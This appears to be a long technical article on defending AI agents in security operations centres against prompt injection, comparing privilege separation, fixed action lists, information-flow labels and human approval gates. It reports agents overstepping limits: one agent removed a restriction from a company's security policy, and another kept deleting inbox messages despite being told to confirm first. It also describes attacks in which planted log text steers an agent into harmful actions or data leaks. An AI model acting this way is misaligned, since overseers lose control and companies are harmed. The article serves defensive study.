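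AWS calls the read-only mode of its MySQL connector a "best-effort safeguard" and says that the real boundary is the database account's permissions. A company that had given the connector an account without write permission would have been safe from the unwanted changes even before the fix. The Doris flaw probably also depended on the database account's permissions. If a user with a read-only account could make changes, the connector presumably reached the database through an account with broader rights.

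A tool that can send any request is harder still to make read-only. Grafana's software displays a company's telemetry, and its connector included a general tool for sending web requests. In August 2026, Grafana disclosed that anyone calling this tool could choose the destination of each request, as well as its method, path and body, and so reach other systems on the company's internal network (Grafana, 2026). It rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10. Restricting the destination is not enough to make such a tool read-only, because the method determines whether a request reads or changes something. If the model can choose the method, the tool is read-only only if its credential lacks permission to make changes.

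The security company Sophos recommends a narrower design in an article for SC Media. The agent calls a tool, such as one that lists firewall rules. A separate program holds the credential, builds the request to a fixed pattern and returns only the parsed answer. The model never receives the credential and can change only a few parameters of the request. Sophos found no single project that provides all of this, so a company would have to assemble it from parts.

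### Credentials in the logs, and permissions the agent can edit

Logs sometimes contain working credentials. Splunk (2026) disclosed in April that its MCP app had been writing users' session and authorisation tokens to an internal log in clear text. By default, only administrators can read that log. But an agent that investigates faults in the logging platform has a reason to read it, and a company might well grant access because the agent would only be reading. An attacker could then plant text that directs the agent to a token with more rights than the agent has.

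The agent would still need a tool that could use the token, such as a command line or one that can send arbitrary requests. A triage agent limited to log searches could only repeat the token in its report, but that would still expose it if the report goes to a chat channel that many people read.

The read-only limit is a setting in some system, often the one that manages accounts. If an agent can write to that system, it can remove the limit. This is especially dangerous for agents that respond to attacks on accounts, since a credential that can disable an employee's account may also be able to grant roles. An attacker could plant a false error report that lists granting the agent's own account another role as the fix. A company can prevent this by blocking the agent's account from changing any policy or role that applies to it.

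George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, described a similar incident that involved no planted text at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, he said that an agent at a Fortune 50 company lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction from the company's security policy. The company discovered the change by accident. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which the company gave the agent its security policy and the agent rewrote it. Both outlets rely on Kurtz, whose company sells software that monitors agents, and neither names the customer, so the story is weak evidence of how often this happens.

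### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which permissions an agent can safely combine. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these three in a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate its actions.

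A triage agent necessarily has the first two, because it reads attackers' text and logs containing employees' names, addresses and activity. Under the rule, it can't also change anything or communicate with the outside world unsupervised. That excludes using a firewall tool and, strictly speaking, closing alerts, since closing an alert changes what the SOC will look at.

Other SOC agents could give up a different property. An agent that examines malware could run files and contact outside servers from an isolated environment that holds no company data. A response agent could change firewall rules as long as no outsider's text reached it.

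The rule extends Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three conditions that together allow data theft, which are private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against the same three conditions. A SOC agent that reads hostile logs and edits the firewall, but can't send anything out, avoids the trifecta but still breaks Meta's rule. Rittenhouse and Johnson cover that case separately by sending every high-impact action to a person, regardless of the agent's confidence.

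Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. It could browse the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. A triage agent that looked up a suspicious address and then read the logs would usually find further addresses there, which it could no longer look up. The MCP maintainers discuss a related idea, in which the program around the model requires more approvals once the agent has read untrusted content. A triage agent reads such content in its first alert, so it would need the extra approvals throughout the session.

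Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that remain possible even when the agent fully satisfies the rule. That description may be fair for a travel assistant, but a false answer from a triage agent can mean that nobody looks at a real intrusion.

### Data that leaves through a read

Meta groups external communication with changing state because a request that changes nothing can still carry data out. When an agent requests a web page, the server receives the requested address, so an attacker can plant text that instructs the agent to put data from the logs into that address. A check for write operations would allow the request because it changes no firewall rule and deletes no file.

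For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources and never ones the agent has composed. That rule is hard to apply to enrichment in a SOC, where the investigation includes looking up suspicious addresses that come from attackers. Visiting one may also alert its owner to the investigation, a risk that Breitinger and colleagues noted with their forensic agent. It is safer to have ordinary software extract the addresses from the log and check them against a copy of the reputation data inside the company, so that the agent never sends a request itself.

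The connector can leak data too. Grafana (2026) disclosed that an outsider without an account could make the same connector send its own access token to a destination they chose, a month before the connector's general request tool needed fixing. If the token had write permission, this read flaw would have let the outsider make changes without involving an agent. Allowing outbound connections only to approved destinations would have kept the token from leaving the network. The MCP maintainers likewise say that network controls and sandboxes should prevent data theft.

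### The cost, and a separate service for response

Read-only permissions slow containment. Canale's simulated company took about three times as long to contain an attack when a person reviewed every alert. VentureBeat compared the security agents that Cisco and CrowdStrike presented at RSAC and concluded that neither company had reconciled human oversight with response at machine speed. Read-only permissions also duplicate work, because after the agent investigates, an analyst reopens the case, repeats some of the searches and enters the change in another console. Sophos warns that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted the agents so much that they were of little use.

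A company can recover much of the speed by separating triage from response without putting a person between them. The triage agent fills in a structured request, and a separate service with write access checks the request and carries it out within seconds.

Cheng and Tsao tried such a division in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, using the same 649 email attacks as in their test of a format check. One agent read the emails but had no tool for sending any, while a second could send emails but saw only the first agent's summary. Two attacks worked when the first agent wrote its summary in ordinary prose, and none worked when it filled in a fixed set of fields. With the fixed fields, attackers' content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the second agent did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive the summary.

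*Twin Agent* (2026) observes that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to need fairly long planted text, so keeping the request short may help. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) goes further and restricts what the reading agent can pass to the acting agent to kinds of value that cannot contain an instruction, such as a number or a choice from a short list.

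It does leave room for a false fact. In the failed-login example, the attacker's text would produce a short, correctly structured request to isolate one payroll computer, with no instructions in it. The email test could not detect this weakness, because an attack there succeeded only if it caused an unauthorised email, while a SOC expects its response service to isolate computers.

The service can avoid the error if the request doesn't contain the address. The triage agent sends the alert's number and the action it recommends, and the service retrieves the source address from the field that the server filled in itself. That field would contain the attacker's real address and no mention of payroll. The attacker could still provoke alerts and influence which action the agent recommends, so the company would also have to decide which actions the service accepts.

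## A fixed list of permitted response actions

A response service can accept only the actions on a short, fixed list and refuse everything else. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model picks the response but cannot write the command that carries it out. Most of the researchers work at Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus. They assume that the attacker controls at least one log the model reads, and they want the list to limit the damage when planted text gets through.

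### From an incident to a command

1. Endpoint agents, which here are ordinary programs without AI, send logs and other events to a central manager. The manager groups related alerts into an incident.
2. The manager sends the model a description of the incident and an excerpt from the log, with sensitive details removed. A proxy built with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening what goes into and out of a model, first asks a language model whether this text contains injected instructions. If the answer is yes, the proxy returns a standard refusal and the main model never receives the incident.
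3. The main model analyses the incident and proposes actions of six types: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script for which the manager has a template. It also names the target.
4. The proxy screens the model's answer for personal data and details of the company's network.
5. The manager checks the action and the target, then inserts the target into a command template for the right operating system.
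6. The endpoint agent runs the command.

No action on the list lets traffic in, so an attacker who poses as the company's vulnerability scanner could not get a firewall rule that allows his traffic. He might still persuade the model not to block him. The custom script is the least restricted of the six action types, because its safety depends on which scripts the company adds.

### One request to block an address

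Suppose the attacker in the failed-login example connects from 203.0.113.9, and the model proposes to block that address. The manager's software makes three checks:

- *Action*: "block IP" must be one of the six types. A proposal to open a port would fail here.
- *Target*: the target must have the form of an IP address. An address with a second command attached would fail.
- *Finished command*: the command must use a program from an approved list, and its arguments must not contain characters that have a special meaning on a command line, or patterns typical of destructive commands.

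As with a parameterised query, the attacker's text cannot become a command.

Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and target. If the planted text leads the model to name the payroll computer, the computer's address passes all three checks, just as 203.0.113.9 does. The screening of the model's answer might stop that request because it looks for private network addresses to prevent leaks, but then it would also stop a request to block an infected computer inside the company.

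### What the screening test measured

Koutidis and colleagues tested the proxy on 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. They ran everything on one Apple computer, using the same 14-billion-parameter open model as both the main model and the screening model.

| Set-up | Adversarial inputs flagged | Ordinary lines flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
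| Full screening | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Pattern filter, then full screening | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first, full screening only if it is suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

Full screening is slow because each input that passes needs three model calls, one after another. The small 3-billion-parameter model saved nearly all of that time but let many adversarial inputs through. When the full proxy rechecked everything the small model had passed, detection returned to 95.0%, but the average number of calls rose to 3.64, more than with full screening alone.

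A fourteen-second delay matters little for a response that waits for a person, but volume could be a bigger problem. One such computer, handling one request at a time, would process about 6,000 a day, far fewer than the alerts a large SOC receives. Grouping alerts into incidents would reduce the number of requests.

For the 25.0% baseline, the researchers asked the bare model to classify each input, and it usually answered "no" when it was unsure. They did not test whether it would have obeyed the inputs it failed to flag, so subtracting 25.0% from 100% does not give an attack success rate. The rise to 94.5% shows better detection, but it does not measure how many harmful actions the screening prevents.

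The inputs were also unlike most of the attacks that have worked on log-reading agents. The researchers took 150 of them from three general jailbreak collections, which test whether a chatbot will help with harmful requests, and placed them in text shaped like log entries. They made the other 50 by disguising some of these prompts with look-alike letters, invisible characters, an encoding or a fake system label. Unlike a supervisor's false approval or a false diagnosis, a request for harmful content is out of place in a log, even when disguised. The detectors that Pasquini and colleagues tried mostly missed false diagnoses. Even among the jailbreaks, ten of the eleven that the screen missed were apparently ambiguous to it. The pattern filter caught all 50 disguised inputs, but the researchers had built it to undo the same four disguises.

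The screen also gives attackers a new way to block analysis. Someone who wants to hide an intrusion could add a blatant override so that the proxy refuses the incident before the main model reads it. Koutidis and colleagues don't describe a way to send refused incidents to an analyst, so a SOC using this design would need to add one.

### Fifty-four alerts and 41 proposals

The researchers also ran three simulated attacks against the whole system. One opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that gives the attacker a command line.

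| Simulated attack | Alerts | Actions proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated SSH logins | 26 | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Correct |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 process to kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Should have disabled the account |

All 41 proposals waited for manual approval, and none ran. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design limited the effects of both kinds of mistake, but this gives the design too much credit. In the reverse-shell case, the model took its target from the wrong field of the alert. They say the manager would have rejected that target because it had the wrong form. If the field had contained a number, the manager would presumably have accepted it as a process ID.

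Checking each action against the list would not have stopped the four blocks in the account case, because the list permits blocking an address. The attacker could have moved to another address and kept using the stolen account.

The 36 correct blocks all named the same simulated attacker, so they are closer to one repeated decision than 36 separate successes. The paper mentions only one alert with planted text in this exercise, and the model handled it correctly. The closed list prevents the model from inventing commands, which is clear from the design without testing. But whether the model picks the right action from the list under attack remains almost untested.

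### A valid target can still be the wrong one

Tools that block addresses automatically had this problem long before language models. NVD's *CVE-2007-4323 Detail* describes a flaw in DenyHosts, a program that reads SSH logs and blocks computers that appear to be attacking. An attacker could put someone else's address in the text his SSH program sent to identify its version, and DenyHosts would block that innocent computer. *Log injection* demonstrates similar attacks on DenyHosts and two other tools, BlockHosts and fail2ban. An attacker could also insert "all" and make DenyHosts block everyone. A check like the one Koutidis and colleagues use would have rejected "all" but accepted an innocent computer's address.

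In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson want a policy engine to judge each tool call by what it touches and what happens if it goes wrong. Established security tools already have some of the parts such an engine needs.

*Protected assets.* Koutidis and colleagues modelled their manager on Wazuh, an open-source SIEM and XDR platform. Wazuh's *Additional information* explains how to list addresses that automatic response must never block. Koutidis and colleagues describe no such list. For their six actions, it would also need to cover accounts, processes and files, such as the emergency administrator account and the backup software. The company has to store the list where the agent can't edit it. Automatic response wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over a protected server, so a request to act against a protected target should go to an analyst instead of being discarded.

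The manager in Koutidis and colleagues' design caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before letting the same rule act on the same target again. This limits the damage a flood of false reports can do at once. But an attacker could use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack, so requests above the cap also need to go to an analyst.

A block can be set to expire, so a customer blocked by mistake gets back in even if nobody notices the error. In an example from Wazuh's *Remediation configuration*, a block ends after 700 seconds. *Wazuh active response*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses 180 seconds for repeated SSH failures. Wazuh can lengthen the block each time the same address offends, which helps against a persistent attacker but keeps an innocent address blocked longer if an attacker repeatedly frames it.

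Expiry works only for actions that software can undo. A network block can expire, but a deleted file can be restored only from a backup. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. The list already includes quarantining a file, so a company could remove deletion from it and lose little.

The manager could check each address against the server's own record, as a separate response service could. This check would also have protected the victims of the DenyHosts flaw. The recorded address is reliable for SSH, which needs a two-way connection, but attackers can forge the source address in some other kinds of traffic. The recorded address may also belong to a VPN or mobile network that many customers share.

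| Request | What would stop it or limit the harm |
|---|---|
| Block an address with a second command attached | The check of the target's form |
| Block the company's DNS server | The protected-asset list |
| Block hundreds of addresses in a minute | The cap on actions |
| Block a payroll computer named only in planted text | Comparison with the recorded source |
| Block an address that customers share with the attacker | Expiry, after some disruption |
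| Block an address when the problem is a stolen account | None of these |

### A guard that asks where an action came from

Another design adds a question that Koutidis and colleagues' checks leave out, namely whose information led to the action. Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, propose a system that finds and repairs security flaws in car software. Every input must carry a record of its source and a level of trust. Before any step runs, fixed rules check four things:

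- The objective is one the system may pursue.
- The type of action suits that objective.
- Every input that fed the action came from an authenticated source.
- The action writes only to trusted destinations.

A separate model then checks whether the action serves the objective. It can block an action that the rules allow but can't approve one they forbid, so fooling it helps an attacker only if the rules also allow the action.

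Petrovic and colleagues say the system never commits an unsafe action without approval, but they did not test the guard under attack. Their experiment measured only how many of 47 planted flaws the system found in nine pieces of car software. Fixed rules found 34%, and adding GPT-4o raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on two clean files.

When the guard refuses a plan, the system tries again with a response at least one level more severe, which could be dangerous in a SOC. The guard checks the new plan too, but an attacker who can provoke refusals could push the system towards harsher proposals. The system also signs its memory of past incidents to prevent tampering. However, a signature only proves which part of the system wrote a record, so a false conclusion that the system reached by itself would still have a valid signature.

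The rule about authenticated sources is hard to apply to logs. A company could count the log server as the source, since the server is authenticated, but then the guard would trust any text an attacker entered as a username. If the company instead counts the outsider who tried to log in as the source, the guard blocks every response to a failed login.

The four checks come from Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, who allow an exception. A user may ask an agent to follow a recipe from a website, so an outside source may prompt an action if the action serves the user's task. Their formula for a secure action includes these two conditions:

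1. The action serves the task.
2. Every source that prompted the action is authenticated, *or* the action serves the task.

Any action that meets condition 1 also meets condition 2, so in the formula the source check never blocks an action on its own. This conflicts with an example in the paper, where a recipe page tells an agent which payment card to use. The paper classifies this as a violation, although buying the ingredients serves the task. In a SOC, isolating the payroll computer would appear to serve the task of stopping an attack, and a judge that accepted the false address would allow it.

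Siu and colleagues also point out that software can't look up which input caused an action and has to infer it from the model's workings. They offer their method as a standard for defences to approximate.

### Two models and a plan

Some designs avoid that inference by keeping outsiders' text away from the model that decides. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six design patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The simplest, the action selector, resembles a closed response list because the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions. But an action selector never reads the results of its actions, whereas Koutidis and colleagues' model reads the attacker's log entry before choosing a response.

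In the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores each answer under a label, and the privileged model can pass the label to a tool without reading the answer.

The quarantined model can still give a wrong answer. It might name the payroll computer when asked which computer a login came from, and the next step of the plan would isolate that computer. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the source of each value. A policy can then forbid isolating a computer whose name came from an outsider's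 text.

Willison favours this approach because it doesn't rely on a model to recognise attacks. He writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. By that standard, a screen that catches 94.5% of jailbreaks is useful only alongside firmer limits.

CaMeL could protect the payroll computer if the interpreter labelled each log field separately, marking the username as untrusted and the server's own record as trusted. The decision whether to respond at all is harder to protect. Suppose a plan uses the quarantined model to judge whether an alert is a real attack and, if the model answers yes, isolates the computer that raised it. The computer's name is trustworthy, but an attacker can influence the model's answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that some plans remain unprotected if labels follow the data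 but not the plan's branches. Labelling the branches as well would mark nearly every response in a SOC as untrusted.

### Early adoption

According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, online by May 2026, no version of CaMeL was ready for production and no mainstream agent software had adopted such patterns. Later that month, Microsoft released a related system called FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, checks the labels before each tool runs, and can send untrusted text to a quarantined model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding agent, though that support covers only some tools.

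A few companies have built their own variants. C1's *Splitting AI agents to contain prompt injection* describes a product for approving employees' access to systems. Quarantined agents summarise free-text requests, and privileged agents work only from the processed results. The quarantined agents cannot approve access, but a false summary could still mislead a privileged agent into approving it.

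FIDES has two limits that matter for security logs. It labels data as trusted if it comes from a tool that the developer forgot to label, so one unlabelled log connector would undo the protection. Also, once untrusted text enters the main model's context, everything after it in that run counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the text. For a triage agent that reads logs directly, this would happen with the first search.

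### When all the evidence is untrusted

Researchers call this spread "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents, without using language models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one, since a policy might block those calls. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely, but the share fell when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, when the work was divided among more agents, and when a few agents held all the tools that introduced restrictive labels.

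Security logs are close to the worst case for this measure. If every search returns text written by outsiders, every call introduces an "untrusted" label, and the share is 100% no matter how the company arranges its agents.

More precise tracking helps when data carries labels from inputs that didn't influence it. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy against untrusted data still blocked all 34 attack calls. In a SOC, though, the attacker's activity is usually the reason for the response, so an accurate tracker would keep the label.

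The company therefore needs rules for when to trust untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an established method called endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A SOC could endorse the source address recorded by its server as grounds for a three-minute block, provided the address is not on the protected list. It might not endorse the same address as grounds for disabling an employee's account, and it would not endorse a computer name typed into a username field for any action.

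Someone has to write such a rule for each action and keep it up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's drawbacks. Where no rule applies, both CaMeL and FIDES can ask a person to decide, but the CaMeL paper warns that people who get too many of these requests may start approving them all.

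## Human approval before a response is carried out

The fixed list accepted a request to isolate the payroll computer because the computer was a valid target and only the reason for isolating it was false. A person might notice the false reason, so many designs add an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. How much the gate helps depends on what that person sees and how often people reject bad proposals.

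### One request, two prompts

Suppose the triage agent in the failed-login example proposes to isolate the payroll computer. The approval gate could show the analyst either the agent's summary or information drawn from the systems involved.

| | Gate that shows the agent's summary | Gate that shows the change and the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Contain the source of the attack" | Isolate one named payroll computer until someone releases it |
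| Source of the failed logins | "A payroll computer" | 203.0.113.9, from the server's own record |
| Attempted username | Left out | The full text, marked as written by an outsider |
| Effect | Left out | Payroll loses its network connection |

An analyst who sees only the agent's summary can check only whether the proposed action follows from it. The action does follow, but the planted text has already corrupted the summary, and any true details the agent has added make it more convincing. An analyst who sees the recorded address can tell that it doesn't belong to the computer the agent wants to isolate.

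Many SOCs will probably start with something close to the first gate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. The researchers told analysts to treat the draft as decision support. But an analyst who decides from the draft alone is relying on the agent's own account of the evidence.

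### What the gate has to do

The pause for human approval has to happen outside the model's control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems, puts the pause in a gateway that every action must pass through. The agent can't bypass the gateway because it has no other network route to the systems it manages.

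The gateway tells the reviewer who made the request and shows the stated reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, which lists what would change without changing it. The approval covers only that call with those arguments, and it expires. This matters because the action a person approves can differ from the one that runs, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes.

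A reviewer needs to be able to tell what a command does before approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. For instance, someone who approves running a script by name also approves whatever the script contains.

The gate also has to show evidence that the agent didn't write, because the request alone is often not enough to judge an action. A request to isolate a computer doesn't show that the failed logins came from elsewhere. Ordinary software should fetch the server's record and put it in the approval prompt, so the agent can't rewrite it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports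 that Google DeepMind expects attackers to target reviewers too, by wearing them out with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

The approval gate has to record the request, what the reviewer saw, who decided and what happened next. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) keeps the decision separate from the technical result, because an approved block can still fail if the firewall returns an error. A SOC that recorded only the approval might think it had contained an attack that was still under way.

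The system also needs to record rejections. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An analyst who refuses to isolate the payroll computer might soon get a request to disable its user's account. In the Kubernetes design, the agent stops after repeated refusals and a person takes over the incident.

### How often reviewers accept a bad proposal

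The best evidence from security work is a Microsoft trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Each of 167 security analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, and 52 worked without it. The others got a queue in the agent's order but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue: a malicious email marked as harmless and a harmless one marked as malicious.

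Other experiments tested people who do not work in security. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Yan asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or reject every action in an assistant's simulated day, including seven that went beyond the assistant's task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often West Point cadets and members of the public followed wrong AI advice in easy identification trials.

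| Reviewers | Field | Bad proposal | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with the agent | Security | Malicious email cleared | 46% (17% made this mistake without the agent) |
| Analysts with the agent | Security | Harmless email accused | 54% (48% without the agent) |
| Paid testers | Coding | Dangerous command | 86% |
| People without software backgrounds | Everyday tasks | Action beyond the task | 40% |
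| General public | Identification | Wrong advice | 18% |
| West Point cadets | Identification | Wrong advice | 8% |

In Bono's trial, a false all-clear from the agent made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email. The agent's false alarms had no clear effect. Analysts working without the agent wrongly flagged nearly half of those same harmless emails as malicious, so the emails must have been hard to judge. Each analyst saw only one false verdict of each kind, so the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

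The analysts had reason to trust the all-clears because Bono had told them that the agent was right about 95% of the emails it called harmless and 80% of those it called malicious. An attacker who plants text in his own email can make the agent much less accurate on that email, and the analyst would still be relying on the published average.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing the agent's all-clears, and Microsoft's product closes the cleared emails without review. This is reasonable if the agent makes only ordinary mistakes, but riskier when someone is trying to cause them. Analysts who saw the agent's misleading verdict still caught 54% of the false all-clears, while automatic closing would have caught none.

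### Habit and automation bias

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These figures come from coding. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The experiment with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but it can't explain why testers approved about five in six of the commands near the start. They may have cared less because they weren't working on their own projects. A SOC analyst whose approval could take the company offline has more reason to read the prompt.

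Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It seems to depend heavily on who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Bono's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar task, and they were paid partly for accuracy, but the false all-clears still misled many of them.

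The design of the gate also affects whether people catch an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort. A gate that approves with one click but requires a written reason for rejection would therefore encourage approval. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated SOC work, the frequency of high-confidence alerts and the wording of explanations could change how much analysts relied on an AI tool; planted text can influence that wording.

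In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners ranked overreliance on AI as a greater concern than hallucination, and most wanted to keep a person involved. Many were willing to adopt the tools anyway because of competitive pressure. The study proposes an experiment in which analysts triage alerts under time pressure while researchers vary the model's reasoning, citations and stated confidence. The results would help show which evidence an approval gate should display.

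### When a model approves instead

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with Auto Mode, in which a second model, a classifier, checks actions before they run. In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The classifier caught 800 commands that testers had approved and missed only six that testers caught.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and after work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from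 12% to 7%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning or tool results, so text planted in a log can't reach it directly. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto Mode, which also scans incoming text. The success rate without such safeguards was only 0.09%, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

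This design could stop an attack like Ghostjacking if the user had asked only for a review of blocked requests, because a DNS change goes beyond that task. It would be less likely to protect the payroll computer. The classifier would receive the user's request to contain an attack and the agent's choice of computer to isolate, but not the server's record showing that the agent chose the wrong one. Anthropic acknowledges that when the user hasn't named a target, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. If an alert started the agent, there might be no specific user request to compare with the action.

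Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test with 128 scenarios from DevOps, the work of running and updating software systems. Auto Mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits to a project's own files skip the classifier. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. But changing live infrastructure resembles incident response more than ordinary coding does. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

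### The risk that remains

If planted text makes the agent propose a harmful action with probability *p*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those proposals, the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *d*). Suppose *p* is 5%. The closest measurement of *d* from security work is Bono's finding that analysts who had the agent caught 46% of false accusations. With that value, the remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.54, or 2.7%.

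| Share caught (*d*) | Basis | Remaining risk if *p* is 5% | Remaining risk if *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No gate | 5% | 90% |
| 13.6% | Testers in the coding experiment | 4.3% | 78% |
| 46% | Analysts judging false accusations | 2.7% | 49% |
| 95% | Assumed, for a gate with good evidence | 0.25% | 4.5% |

The 90% column is based on how often the older models in Pasquini and colleagues' study proposed the attacker's fix. When an agent is that easy to mislead, even a very good approval gate leaves a substantial risk.

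Bono's analysts were sorting emails, so 46% is only a rough guide to how they would judge a firewall change. The errors they faced were also artificial, whereas planted text that has already fooled a model may be unusually persuasive, and reviewers might catch fewer of the proposals it leads to. But an approval gate that displays contradictory evidence should help them catch more.

The SOC's response to a rejection also matters because attackers can try again. If every rejection leads analysts to find the planted text and shut the attacker out, the attacker succeeds only if the first harmful proposal is approved. A persistent attacker's overall chance of success then approaches 1 − *d*, or 54% in this example. If analysts reject the action without investigating, that chance approaches 100% over enough attempts. A rejected action should therefore trigger an investigation into what the agent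 read.

The formula doesn't cover an agent that wrongly closes an alert, unless closing alerts also requires approval. Bono's false all-clears suggest that reviewers would miss many of those mistakes too.

### The case against approving everything

Attackers now use AI agents as well. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's estimate that these agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while a human attacker issues dozens. In July 2026, an AI agent took 12 minutes and 42 seconds to complete an attack on a decoy system run by Amazon. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike now says "breakout time is over" as a measure, because intruders leave too little time between first access and their next move.

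Criminal groups also hand over access to each other faster. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the median time between one group's break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

A slow response gives an intruder time to steal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that the fastest data theft recorded by the security company ReliaQuest in 2025 took six minutes. ReliaQuest says containment takes an average of four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours without automation. The company has an interest in that comparison, and considering approvals probably doesn't account for most of the 16 hours.

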